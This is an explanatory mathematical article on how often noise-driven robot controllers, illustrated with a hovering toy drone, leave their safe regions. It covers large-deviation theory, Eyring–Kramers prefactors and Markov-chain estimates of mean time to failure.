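# How often noise-driven policies leave safe regions

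## What does it mean for a noisy policy to leave a safe region?

Many learned controllers for robots, drones and vehicles act with deliberate randomness. A controller in training adds small random changes to its actions to try things it otherwise never would, and some controllers also use random numbers to pick each action in ordinary operation. Nearly all of these changes are harmless, but very occasionally a run of them pushes the machine the same way for long enough to carry it out of its safe region. Kramers studied the same problem in physics in 1940, when he worked out how often thermal noise carries a particle over an energy barrier. Around 1970, Freidlin and Wentzell extended the theory to systems not described by an energy function. Yan (2026) recounts this history in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*.

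A small drone has to hover at a fixed point, called the set point. Twenty times a second it measures its state and sends out a command, using a rule called its policy. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the drone moves along one line, its state is its position x in metres to the right of the set point, and its command is a velocity. The policy sets the velocity to −x metres per second, so a drone half a metre to the right moves left at half a metre per second. Without noise, the drone slides back towards the set point, losing about 63% of its remaining distance every second. This noise-free motion is called the drift. To add exploration noise, the controller draws a Gaussian random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s at each step, adds it to the command and holds the result until the next step. This makes the drone jitter around the set point.

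A noisy policy leaves a safe region when the system it controls crosses a chosen limit. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learns to hover at the origin, and straying more than 0.6 m from it counts as a crash. We use the same limit here. The safe set contains the states within 0.6 m of the origin, and the exit time is the first moment the drone is outside this set. Cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, has similar limits. An episode of Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* ends once the pole leans more than 12° or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre.

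### Safe is not the same as recoverable

The safe region differs from the basin of attraction, which is the set of states from which the drone returns to the set point with the noise switched off. The policy and the physics determine the basin, whereas people choose the 0.6 m limit. For the toy drone every x lies in the basin, so at 0.7 m it counts as crashed even though it would return to the set point without noise. Real drones can recover from much worse. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learns to regain an upright hover after a fall. Engineers sometimes allow excursions on purpose, using what *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) calls soft constraints, which permit temporary violations but penalize them.

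The opposite mistake, treating a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable, is more serious. A test vehicle in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) can accelerate or brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² and moves at 2 m/s near an obstacle. Stopping from that speed takes 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 m. If the vehicle is 3 m from a wall with no room to swerve, it violates no constraint yet, but even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall two seconds later at 1 m/s.

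Control theorists distinguish the failure set, the states where failure has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, the states from which it has become inevitable. This distinction is central to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025). The remaining states, from which some controller can still avoid failure forever, form the viability kernel, as in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025). The tube and the kernel depend on the best that any controller could do, while the basin of attraction depends only on the policy on board. A state can therefore be viable but outside the basin, which means that a better controller would save the drone there but the current one will not.

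A state that is both safe and inside the basin can still lead to failure without noise if the path back overshoots the limit. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if every path that starts in it stays in it. Designers can also set the boundary early. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) hand control to a backup controller at a tilt below the one at which the backup's commands reach the motors' limit, so the motors can still carry out those commands in full when it takes over.

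Gaussian noise spoils forward invariance, because a Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily large. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, studied simple walkers on randomly uneven ground and pointed out that under many kinds of noise, the Gaussian among them, such a robot is bound to fall eventually, however long it walks first. They borrowed the physicists' word metastable for this behaviour, and measured stability by the mean first-passage time (MFPT), the average time or number of steps until failure. (Real motors clip large commands, and clipping can rule some exits out altogether. The Gaussian is a model.)

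### The model and the size of its noise

The standard model of a system with drift and noise is

dX = b(X) dt + √(2ε) dW.

X is the state, b is the drift, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of many small independent random steps. Over a short time dt, the state moves by the drift times dt plus a Gaussian kick with mean zero and variance 2ε dt, so the noise intensity ε sets the size of the kicks. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) uses this same form. Yan writes √ε in place of √(2ε), so each ε in Yan's formulas becomes 2ε here.

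A digital controller does not produce Brownian motion. It draws a number, holds it for a time Δt, and draws again. Let s be the standard deviation of the draws and g the gain, meaning how much one unit of action changes the state's rate of change. A single draw ξ shifts the state by gξΔt, which has variance g²s²Δt². A stretch of time T contains T/Δt independent draws, and their variances add up to g²s²ΔtT. The Brownian term over the same stretch has variance 2εT. Setting the two equal gives

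ε = g²s²Δt/2.

The toy drone has g = 1, s = 0.2 m/s and Δt = 0.05 s, so ε = 0.001 m²/s. With a drift of −x, the long-run variance of the position is numerically equal to ε, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 cm and the 0.6 m limit is 19 standard deviations away. Raising s to 1 m/s multiplies ε by 25 and puts the limit less than four standard deviations away. The mean exit time falls by a far larger factor, because it scales like exp(barrier/ε).

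*From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) proves that noise from held draws becomes Brownian motion as Δt shrinks to zero, for one-dimensional systems whose coefficients vary smoothly enough. The paper gives the action noise a variance of 1/Δt. With that variance, the formula gives ε = g²/2 and a noise term g dW, which matches the paper's result. The paper's equation also includes noise from the environment, such as wind. The variances of independent noise sources add, so environmental noise of size σ raises 2ε from g²s²Δt to g²s²Δt + σ².

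Their variance must grow as the step shrinks. If s stays fixed while the controller runs faster, ε falls in proportion to Δt, because more draws cancel each other within each second. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) contains this argument, and *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) makes it precise by showing that, as Δt goes to zero, the state follows the drift averaged over the policy's random actions, plus any noise from the environment. The effect is large at ordinary control rates. In *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a dot exploring a square arena for ten simulated seconds covers much less ground at 100 Hz than at 10 Hz. By the formula, its ε is ten times smaller at 100 Hz. *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization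 via sustained actions* (2023) corrects for this by making the action's variance inversely proportional to how long the controller holds it, which keeps s²Δt constant. A noise level is therefore of little use for estimating risk without the control frequency.

The gain matters even more, since it is squared. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, found that exploration noise mild enough for controlling the height of a 27-gram drone pushed the drone past its tilt limit of 0.8 radians within a few steps when they applied it to the rotors separately. By their figures, an extra 0.05 N of total thrust accelerates the drone at 1.9 m/s² and moves it about 2 mm in one step of 0.05 s. The same 0.05 N as an imbalance between the rotors produces an angular acceleration of roughly 140 rad/s², and a single such step tips the drone past the limit by the end of the third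 step if nothing corrects it. Noise in this more realistic drone acts directly on velocity and rotation rate, and affects position and tilt only through them, so the single number ε must be replaced by a matrix with zeros for the directions that the noise does not push directly.

### Three places where noise can enter

So far the noise has been added directly to the action. In the notation of *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the controller executes μ(x; θ) + noise, where μ is the noise-free policy, θ is its parameters (usually the weights of a neural network), and the noise is drawn afresh at every step. When the steps are short, the state follows the diffusion above.

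That holds only if successive draws are independent. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated robot arm with only noise for 50 steps at a time and recorded how far the gripper got from its starting point. The average distance was 24.5 cm with independent ("white") noise, 47.0 cm with pink noise, whose draws are correlated over time, and 61.4 cm with red noise, whose draws are more strongly correlated. All three had the same variance per draw. Correlated draws do not cancel, so the formula for ε underestimates the spread. The state also stops being a Markov process, one whose future depends only on its present, unless the state is defined to include the noise's recent history.

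Noise can instead be part of the procedure that picks the action, so that the controller executes the result of a random computation rather than adding noise to a clean action. Examples are Langevin sampling (repeated steps uphill on a score, with noise added at each) and diffusion policies (which turn a random starting sample into an action by removing noise). Jia and colleagues cover all such cases by writing the action as a function of the state and a random draw. With a fresh draw at every step, the drone's motion is a Markov chain, a process that jumps from state to state, and the distribution of these jumps depends on where the drone is. Near an obstacle, the actions might cluster around "left" and "right" with little between them, which no single s can describe. The sampler also runs a separate random process in the space of actions, which finishes before the drone moves.

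With parameter noise, the controller executes μ(x; θ + noise), drawing the noise once at the start of each episode (one run from reset to reset) and then holding it fixed. Within an episode, the drone therefore follows a deterministic drift, though not the intended one. Suppose the toy policy asks for −kx and each episode draws k from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. About 4 draws in 10,000 make k negative, and the drone then runs away from the set point. In every other episode it stays safe for as long as it flies. Once flights are long enough for the drones with negative k to leave the safe region, extending them adds no further failures, whereas action noise adds risk with every hour of flight. The state-dependent exploration that López and Cruz tested alongside coloured noise behaves much like this, because they redraw its random matrix only when an episode begins.

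### Per step, per episode, per hour

Let p be the probability that a drone still inside the safe set leaves it during the next step. For a metastable system, p soon settles to a constant. Byl and Tedrake computed it for a rimless wheel, which is a hub with eight spokes, rolling down a slope. The slope's angle varies at random from step to step with a standard deviation of 1.5°. The wheel takes about 643,600 steps on average to fail, so p is about 1.55 × 10⁻⁶. The effect of the wheel's starting condition shrinks by roughly half with each step, so the same value applies to almost every starting speed.

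If the drone has the same per-step failure probability p, its probability of failing during an episode of K steps is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is close to Kp when Kp is small. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the K-step exit probability, and it includes excursions that end safely. Schulte and colleagues use 100-step episodes for their drone, which would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Cart-pole episodes run to 500 steps, and the same p then gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the failure rate per episode depends on the episode's length as well as on the controller. At 20 steps a second, the drone takes 72,000 steps an hour. If it restarts after each failure, it would fail 0.11 times an hour on average, or once every 8.9 hours, with a 10.6% chance of at least one failure in a given hour.

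Very short episodes distort the conversion. Each episode starts at the set point, and the toy drone takes a second or two to reach its usual jitter, so a rate measured over half-second episodes would be too low for long flights.

The expected number of exits grows in proportion to the number of copies running. Auburn University's *INSY 7380 Reference* gives the reliability engineering version: for independent units with constant failure rates, the rates add, and the mean time to the first failure is one divided by their sum. A thousand of these drones would produce about 112 exits an hour, the first after 32 seconds on average. Shared causes, such as a gust that hits the whole fleet or a bad parameter draw common to every drone, cluster the exits in time but don't change their expected number. For a thousand drones flying continuously to average one exit a year between them, p would have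 to be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², or one exit in about 630 billion steps.

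## Why do exits become exponentially rarer as the noise shrinks?

The toy drone leaves its safe set only after a run of draws that push it in the same direction. With s = 0.2 m/s, a typical draw moves it about a centimetre before the next one replaces it, and the drift immediately starts to undo that movement. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and every factor in the product shrinks as the noise shrinks.

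Suppose the drone's distance from the set point grows by a factor of e every second until it reaches the 0.6 m limit. At distance x the drift pulls inward at x metres per second, so the noise has to supply 2x, half to cancel the drift and half to move the drone outward. In the last second the drone goes from 0.22 m to 0.6 m, and the average draw has to rise from 0.44 to 1.2 m/s. If the noise's standard deviation s is 1 m/s, the twenty draws in that second are fairly ordinary, and are unusual only in that they all push outward. If s is 0.2 m/s, all twenty lie between 2.2 and 6 standard deviations from zero. Freidlin and Wentzell's theory applies this calculation to every possible path.

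### What a path costs

To follow a chosen path φ, whose velocity is φ̇, the noise's kick over a short time dt must equal (φ̇ − b(φ)) dt. A Gaussian with variance v has a density at the value k proportional to exp(−k²/2v), and the kick's variance is 2ε dt, so this step contributes a factor of exp(−|φ̇ − b(φ)|² dt/4ε). Multiplying the factors for all the steps adds up their exponents:

P(X stays close to φ) ≈ exp(−I(φ)/2ε), where I(φ) = ½∫|φ̇ − b(φ)|² dt.

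I(φ) measures how hard the noise must push for the state to follow the path φ. It is zero for a path that follows the drift and grows with the square of the push. Berglund credits Schilder with the case of no drift, and Wentzell and Freidlin with the general one. The sign ≈ means only that, for paths of a fixed duration, 2ε times the logarithm of the probability tends to −I(φ) as ε goes to zero. The derivation assumes that the noise pushes the state in every direction.

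A path is more likely when its action is smaller, where the action is half the squared push the noise must supply, integrated over time. Suppose the drift is −x and the state travels from 0 to 1 at constant speed in a time T. The action is then T/6 + 1/2 + 1/(2T). It is 5.5 for T = 0.1, because the noise has to supply a high speed, and 2.2 for T = 10, because the noise has to hold the state against the drift for so long. The best constant speed takes about 1.7 time units and gives an action of 1.077. A path that speeds up on the way, as the drone's did above, brings the action down towards 1, and no path does better. At ε = 0.025, the path with T = 0.1 is less likely than a path with action near 1 by a factor of about e⁹⁰.

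With ratios like that, the cheapest path accounts for nearly all of the probability of reaching a given state. Its cost is the quasipotential of that state. Write x* for the stable equilibrium (the drone's set point) and Q(z) for the quasipotential of z:

Q(z) = the smallest I(φ) over all paths from x* to z, of any duration.

The barrier H is half the smallest value of Q on the boundary of the safe set.

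### From one attempt to a mean exit time

The step from paths to exit times uses repeated attempts. Pick a length of time T, long enough for a path of nearly the least cost to reach the boundary, and cut the flight into windows of that length. In any one window a drone that starts near x* leaves the safe set with probability p, which is about exp(−H/ε). If it does not leave, the drift almost certainly brings it back near x*, and the next window is a fresh attempt with the same odds. The number of windows until the first success then has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six. The mean exit time is therefore about T·exp(H/ε). Since T does not depend on ε, it drops out of the limit that Freidlin and Wentzell proved for the exit time τ:

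ε log E[τ] → H as ε → 0.

Chemists had long known this dependence as Arrhenius' law, which gives a reaction's rate as a function of temperature. Each halving of ε squares the exponential factor exp(H/ε). If H/ε goes from 5 to 10, the factor goes from 148 to about 22,000, and the next halving takes it to about 485 million.

The theorem requires the safe set to be bounded and to lie, with its boundary, inside the basin of attraction of a single stable equilibrium. Day adds in *Mathematical Approaches to the Problem of Noise-Induced Exit* that the original analysis assumed the drift crosses the boundary inward at a nonzero angle. The 0.6 m limit satisfies this assumption because the drift there still carries the drone home at 0.6 m/s. The assumption fails at the edge of a basin of attraction, where the drift runs along the boundary, and Day describes that case as harder to treat.

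The mean exit time is a fair guide to single runs because a few enormous values do not dominate it. Almada (2014), in *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem*, states that for any small δ, the probability that a single run's exit time lies between exp((H − δ)/ε) and exp((H + δ)/ε) tends to one as the noise shrinks.

### Why the quasipotential is twice the height

The minimisation over paths has a simple answer when the drift runs downhill on some landscape, meaning that b = −∇U for a function U called the potential. The toy drone is an example, with U = x²/2. Suppose the slope at some point is g, so the drift runs downhill at speed g, and the path climbs at speed v. The noise then has to supply v + g. The quantity being minimised, called the action, grows by ½(v + g)² per unit of time, while the path gains height at the rate vg. Each unit of height therefore adds (v + g)²/(2vg) to the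 action. This is smallest when v = g, where it equals 2. The minimising path therefore climbs exactly as fast as the drift would descend, and its action is twice the height gained.

In several dimensions the same result comes from completing the square in the path cost:

I(φ) = ½∫|φ̇ − ∇U(φ)|² dt + 2[U(end) − U(start)].

The integral is never negative, and it is zero for a path that runs straight uphill, with φ̇ = ∇U. Such a path is a return path in reverse. It takes infinitely long to leave x*, where the slope is zero, but starting a short distance away changes the action only slightly. The smallest quasipotential on the boundary is therefore twice the height of the boundary's lowest point above x*. The barrier H is half of that, so it equals the height. For the drone, H is 0.6²/2 = 0.18 m²/s.

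### Drifts that have no height

Most controlled machines have no such landscape. If the state includes both position and velocity, velocity changes position, but position changes velocity only through the controller, so the drift is not the gradient of any function. The integral of the drift along a route from x* to the boundary then depends on the route.

Take two coordinates with drift (−x + y, −y) and a safe set consisting of the disc of radius 1. Both coordinates decay at rate 1, but y also pushes x. Without the push, every point on the circle has a barrier of 0.5. With it, the minimisation gives

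Q = 0.8x² − 0.8xy + 1.2y²,

whose smallest value on the circle is 0.553, at two opposite points 32° from the x-axis. The barrier is now only 0.276. At ε = 0.025, exp(H/ε) falls from 485 million to about 63,000. The cheap path gets y to do part of the work: the noise pushes y up, and the drift then carries x outward at no cost. An engineer who checked only the eigenvalues of this drift would find −1 twice, with or without the push, and would see no reason for the difference.

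Bouchet and Reygner (2015), in *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes*, explain what replaces the landscape. Where the quasipotential is smooth, the drift splits into a part that runs straight down it and a part ℓ that runs along its level lines:

b = −½∇Q + ℓ, with ℓ perpendicular to ∇Q.

(Their path cost has a factor of ¼ in place of ½, so their quasipotential is half of Q.) The most likely exit path follows +½∇Q + ℓ. It reverses the downhill part of the motion and keeps the sideways part, so a system that spirals clockwise into its equilibrium also spirals clockwise on its way out. Running the recovery path backwards would give the wrong exit path, because it would spiral counterclockwise.

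Taking the dot product of both sides of the split with ∇Q gives the equation b·∇Q + ½|∇Q|² = 0, which the formula for Q above satisfies. Finding Q is the difficult part. For a controller whose drift comes from a neural network, the minimisation has to be done numerically. Q can also have creases, for instance where two quite different paths to the same state both attain the minimum. Le Peutrec, Michel and Nectoux (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers formula for the mean exit time of non-Gibbsian elliptic processes*, note that Q is smooth on a large part of the basin but not necessarily on all of it, and call finding the smooth regions a very challenging task. The exponential law holds even when Q has creases, but the sharper formulas below need Q to be smooth around the exit path.

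### The factor in front of the exponential

Mean exit times of exp(H/ε) and 1,000·exp(H/ε) satisfy the exponential law equally well, since it fixes only the logarithm. For a drift with a potential, the Eyring–Kramers formula supplies the missing prefactor. It describes the passage from one valley of U, with its lowest point at x*, to a neighbouring valley over the saddle z*, the lowest pass between them:

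E[τ] ≈ (2π/|λ|) · √(|det ∇²U(z*)| / det ∇²U(x*)) · exp(H/ε).

Here ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives of U. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the landscape, and its determinant is their product. At the saddle exactly one curvature, λ, is negative, because U falls along the direction of travel and rises to both sides.

The prefactor depends on three quantities. The curvature λ measures how sharply the ground falls away beyond the pass. When |λ| is small, the top is flat and the state wanders back and forth for longer before it descends, which lengthens the mean exit time. Because λ also appears in the determinant at the saddle, its net effect is a factor of 1/√|λ|. The other curvatures at the saddle describe the width of the pass, and a wide pass shortens the mean exit time because more routes lead through it. The determinant at x* describes the valley floor. In a wide valley the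 state has more room to wander and is less often at the foot of the pass, so the mean exit time is longer. In one dimension only the curvatures at x* and z* remain, and the prefactor is 2π/√(U″(x*)|U″(z*)|).

Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein first fully proved the formula in 2004. Berglund states the theorem for a potential with two valleys separated by a single saddle, where no curvature is zero at the minimum or the saddle. The relative error shrinks roughly like √ε. If a curvature is zero, the formula gives zero or infinity, and the power of ε in the prefactor changes. Berglund shows that the prefactor shrinks like ε^(1/4) when one saddle is about to split into two. In an example from *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026), the lowest points of the valley are not isolated, and the prefactor grows like log(1/ε)/√ε. The exponential factor stays the same in both cases.

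### A safety limit is usually on a slope

People who quote Kramers' formula for a safety problem often have the wrong boundary for it. The 0.6 m limit is not a pass between two valleys. It is a line drawn partway up a hillside, where the drift still points firmly inward. Lelièvre (2018), in *Mathematical foundations of Accelerated Molecular Dynamics methods*, gives the formula for this case. In one dimension, with a single exit point z, it reads

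E[τ] ≈ √(2πε/U″(x*)) · (1/|U′(z)|) · exp(H/ε).

The slope U′(z) replaces the curvature at the saddle, and the prefactor is now proportional to 1/√ε. If nothing stopped the state at the limit, its long-run density there would be √(U″(x*)/2πε)·exp(−H/ε). The exit rate is that density times the drift speed there, U′(z). For the same height, a steeper slope means more exits, because a stronger inward drift across the limit needs an equally strong outward flow from the noise to balance it.

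Using the saddle formula here overstates the mean time to failure, so the policy looks safer than it is. With curvatures and slope all of magnitude 1 and ε = 0.025, the formula gives a prefactor of 6.3 instead of the correct 0.40, which makes the estimated time 16 times too long. The error grows as the noise shrinks.

In higher dimensions the formula sums over the lowest points of the boundary and includes the boundary's curvature at each. Lelièvre requires a smooth, bounded safe set, a potential with one critical point inside it, a drift that points strictly inward everywhere on the boundary, and no zero curvatures at the minimum or at the low points of the boundary. A further condition compares distances along the landscape between those low points. Lelièvre reports numerical tests in simple geometries where this condition failed and the prefactors of the exit probabilities differed from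 those predicted.

A boundary that runs exactly through the saddle falls between the two formulas. From the saddle, the state is equally likely to continue into the next valley or fall back, so the mean time to first reach the boundary is half the mean time to cross into the next valley. Lelièvre expected this based on a formal calculation and left the proof to later work. *Eyring-Kramers exit rates for the overdamped Langevin dynamics* (2022) addresses this case.

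### Prefactors for more realistic drifts

Without a potential, the prefactor gains another factor, which depends on how the sideways flow ℓ spreads out or converges along the whole exit path. Bouchet and Reygner derived it for escape over a saddle by a formal calculation, and Le Peutrec and colleagues proved a version for boundaries on a slope. In an example from Le Peutrec and colleagues, with a round safe set and a barrier of 0.5, adding a swirl to the drift leaves the barrier unchanged but multiplies or divides the mean exit time by e, depending on the swirl's direction. The two directions therefore differ by a factor of 7.4. This is far smaller than the factor of about 7,700 that the coupling between x and y produced through the barrier at ε = 0.025, and unlike that factor, it stays the same as ε shrinks. For a first estimate of risk, work on the barrier is therefore more useful than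 work on this extra factor.

The theorem of Le Peutrec and colleagues needs noise in every direction, which a real drone lacks. Kramers had already treated a case without it, a particle with friction γ whose noise acts only on its velocity. In the version Lelièvre gives for a particle of unit mass, the exponent is unchanged, and the |λ| in front of the square root becomes (√(γ² + 4|λ|) − γ)/2, the rate at which the noise-free particle moves away from the saddle. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Law for the Hypoelliptic Third-Order Langevin Diffusion*, extended this to a system of three linked variables, where the noise drives only the last and reaches the position only indirectly. The prefactor again depends on the rate of departure from the saddle, which is now the positive root of a cubic equation. Kramers' result can't be applied directly to a drone, because his equation ties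 the strength of the noise to the friction, as heat does in physics, and a robot's exploration noise need not be related to its damping.

### Where the exit happens, and when

The theory also predicts where failure occurs. If Q has a single lowest point on the boundary, the exit point concentrates there as ε goes to zero, under the same conditions as the exit-time theorem. For a drift with a potential, the probability of leaving near some other boundary point y is about exp(−(U(y) − U(z*))/ε), where z* is now the lowest boundary point. For example, if the drift is −x and the limits are −1 and 1.1, the right limit is only a tenth further from the origin than the left, but it accounts for just 28% of exits at ε = 0.1 and 1.6% at ε = 0.025. At low noise, an engineer could reasonably focus most monitoring on one small stretch of the boundary.

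The prediction of where exits occur is less useful when several boundary points tie for the lowest path cost. Day points out that the path costs then do not determine how exits divide among those points. If the boundary is itself a closed loop of the drift, every point on it has the same path cost, so the exponential theory does not narrow down the exit point at all.

The waiting time has a definite distribution too. Day proved in 1983, again under the conditions of the exit-time theorem, that

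P(τ > s·E[τ]) → exp(−s) for every s > 0.

Waiting times of this kind are memoryless, so a drone that has hovered safely for ten hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has hovered for ten minutes. About 1% of runs fail within the first hundredth of the mean exit time, and half fail before 69% of it. The mean exit time is therefore enough to calculate the probability of failure over any period longer than the settling time.

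Day's theorem applies in the limit of vanishing noise, but Lelièvre describes an exact counterpart that holds at any noise level. Among the runs that have not yet left the safe set, the distribution of the state settles to a fixed shape, called the quasi-stationary distribution. From then on, the remaining time until exit is exactly exponentially distributed and independent of where the exit will happen. The result also holds in discrete time whenever such a distribution exists, which explains why the per-step failure probability p of a walking robot or a digitally controlled drone soon becomes constant.

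### One example in full

Let the drift be −x, start at 0, and stop at the first exit from [−1, 1]. Write m(x) for the mean exit time from x. Over a short time dt the clock advances by dt, so the expected remaining time must fall by dt on average. This gives the equation

εm″ − xm′ = −1, with m(−1) = m(1) = 0.

Integrating twice from the centre outward gives the exact answer:

m(0) = (1/ε) ∫₀¹ exp(x²/2ε) ∫₀ˣ exp(−y²/2ε) dy dx.

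For small ε the inner integral is half of a Gaussian bell, with area ½√(2πε). The outer integrand rises so steeply that only values of x within about ε of 1 matter, and it contributes ε·exp(1/2ε). The product, divided by ε, is

m(0) ≈ ½√(2πε) · exp(1/2ε).

This is the slope formula with H = ½, halved because the state can leave at either end. Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, derives both the integral and the approximation in the language of a particle on a spring. Evaluating the two gives:

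| ε | H/ε | Leading-order time | Exact time | Exact ÷ leading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 6,173 | 6,546 | 1.06 |
| 0.025 | 20 | 96.1 million | 98.8 million | 1.03 |

The time unit is the drift's settling time, which is one second for the toy drone. The approximation is 11% too low at the highest noise level, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, as the slope theorem predicts. This is very good agreement for a quantity that changes by a factor of 1.5 million down the table. The starting point hardly matters unless it is close to a limit.

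Small errors in the inputs distort the estimate much more than the approximation does. Raising ε by a tenth, from 0.025 to 0.0275, divides the mean time by nearly six. A steady wind that moves the resting point a tenth of the way towards one limit lowers the barrier from 0.5 to 0.405. Grebenkov's formula for an off-centre spring then gives a mean time of 4.8 million, down from 96 million.

The same calculation applies to the toy drone, whose limit is 0.6 m. With s = 1 m/s, ε is 0.025 and H/ε is 7.2, and the exact integral gives a mean exit time of 482 seconds, about eight minutes. By Day's law, about 12% of flights would end within the first minute. A drone that draws its noise only twenty times a second lasts somewhat longer, because Brownian motion includes brief excursions between steps that the drone never makes. With s = 0.2 m/s, H/ε is 180 and the mean exit time is about 10⁷⁷ seconds.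 A gust or a flat battery will end the flight long before then, but exploration noise of this size, acting alone, will not bring the drone down.

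## How is the exit rate of a particular controller calculated?

The toy drone has only one coordinate, so a single integral gives its mean exit time. A real drone has at least twelve (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate), and its drift may come from a neural network. The right calculation depends mainly on whether the drift is linear and on how many coordinates the state has. Every method below uses a model of the drift and the noise, so errors in the model lead to errors in the calculated exit rate.

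### Linear feedback

Close to the set point most controllers behave almost linearly, and the model becomes

dX = AX dt + √(2ε) B dW.

The matrix A combines the physics with the policy, and B records which coordinates the noise pushes and how hard. The noise spreads the state out and the drift pulls it back in until the two balance. The state then has a Gaussian distribution with covariance 2εΣ, where Σ solves the Lyapunov equation

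AΣ + ΣAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0.

The first two terms are the rate at which the drift changes the spread, and the last is the rate at which the noise adds to it. The density of this Gaussian at x is proportional to exp(−xᵀΣ⁻¹x/4ε). Since a long-run density falls off like exp(−Q/2ε), the quasipotential is

Q(x) = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

As a small case, take a drone on a line whose motors set its acceleration. Its state is its position x and velocity v, the policy commands an acceleration of −kx − cv, and the noise pushes only v. The Lyapunov equation then reduces to three ordinary equations: 2Σ₁₂ = 0, Σ₂₂ = kΣ₁₁ and 2cΣ₂₂ = 1. They give Σ₁₁ = 1/(2ck) and Σ₂₂ = 1/(2c), so

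Q = ckx² + cv².

Noise most easily reaches the limit x = L at v = 0, where the barrier is H = ckL²/2. With k = 4 s⁻², c = 1 s⁻¹ and L = 0.6 m, H is 0.72. Noise of 2 m/s² in the commanded acceleration, redrawn twenty times a second, gives ε = 0.1 and H/ε = 7.2, which is the toy drone's value at s = 1 m/s. Doubling the damping c doubles H/ε and multiplies exp(H/ε) by about 1,340.

The noise here never pushes the position directly. *Output Aiming Control* (Meerkov and Runolfsson, 1987) proved that the exponential law still holds for a limit on any output y = DX of a stable linear system, as long as the noise eventually reaches every coordinate. For the limits ±L, the result (with the paper's ε² written as 2ε) is H = L²/(4DΣDᵀ). The long-run variance of y is 2εDΣDᵀ, so H/ε is half the squared number of standard deviations between the set point and the limit. An engineer can therefore estimate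 the exponent from the variance of y in a flight log, provided that the controller stays linear all the way to the limit. If the motors saturate before then, they pull back less strongly than the linear model assumes, so the true barrier is lower.

The formula also shows how much improving the feedback could help. Meerkov and Runolfsson (1988), in *Residence time control*, found that feedback can make the mean exit time as long as desired if the noise enters only through the channels that the controller uses, but only up to a certain bound if it enters elsewhere. Exploration noise meets the first condition because it is part of the command. If the toy drone's policy is −κx instead of −x, the barrier is κL²/2, which grows without limit as κ rises.

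A digital controller can follow this advice only up to a gain of κ = 1/Δt. With held draws, the variance of the toy drone's position is s²Δt/(κ(2 − κΔt)), which is smallest at that gain. Each command then cancels all of the previous displacement and leaves only the newest draw, so the standard deviation never falls below sΔt, or 5 cm for s = 1 m/s. A higher gain increases the variance, and at κ = 2/Δt or above the drone is unstable. Runolfsson (1988) showed in *Residence time control of systems subject to measurement noise* that sensor noise limits the longest achievable residence time even in continuous time.

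### A matrix with a failure state

*Domain Recurrence and Probabilistic Analysis of Residence Time of Stochastic Systems* (Yin, Ding and Khoo, 2018) notes that residence-time control suits linear systems with small additive noise. If the drift is nonlinear but the state has only a few coordinates, an engineer can divide the state space into cells and treat the motion as a Markov chain on them, with an extra state for failure that the chain never leaves. Simulating one step from each cell, for each value the noise can take, gives a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j.

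The mean number of steps to failure from cell i, mᵢ, is one more than the average of the same quantity after the next step. Let T̂ be T without the row and column for the failure state. Then

m = (I − T̂)⁻¹1,

where 1 is a column of ones.

Suppose a crude model of a drone has only two cells, "centre" and "edge". From the centre, the drone stays with probability 0.9 and moves to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8, stays with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.1. Solving the two equations for the mean time to failure gives 100 steps from the centre and 90 from the edge.

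Eigenvalues give nearly the same answer with less detail. The largest eigenvalue of T is always 1 and belongs to the failure state. The second largest, λ₂, is the fraction of surviving drones that survive the next step, once the starting cell no longer matters. The per-step failure probability is therefore 1 − λ₂, and

MFPT ≈ 1/(1 − λ₂).

In the two-cell example, λ₂ is 0.9899 and the formula gives 99 steps. The formula works best when failure is rare, because the effect of the starting state then fades long before the chain fails.

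Byl and Tedrake calculated the MFPT for the rimless wheel by dividing its speed into 250 values, adding a failure state for a wheel too slow to complete its next step, and computing the next speed for each of 601 slopes. With a slope noise of 1.5°, λ₂ is 0.999998446, which corresponds to an MFPT of about 643,600 steps. Most failures in the model start from an ordinary speed and result from a single unlucky step, whereas the toy drone fails only after a run of outward draws.

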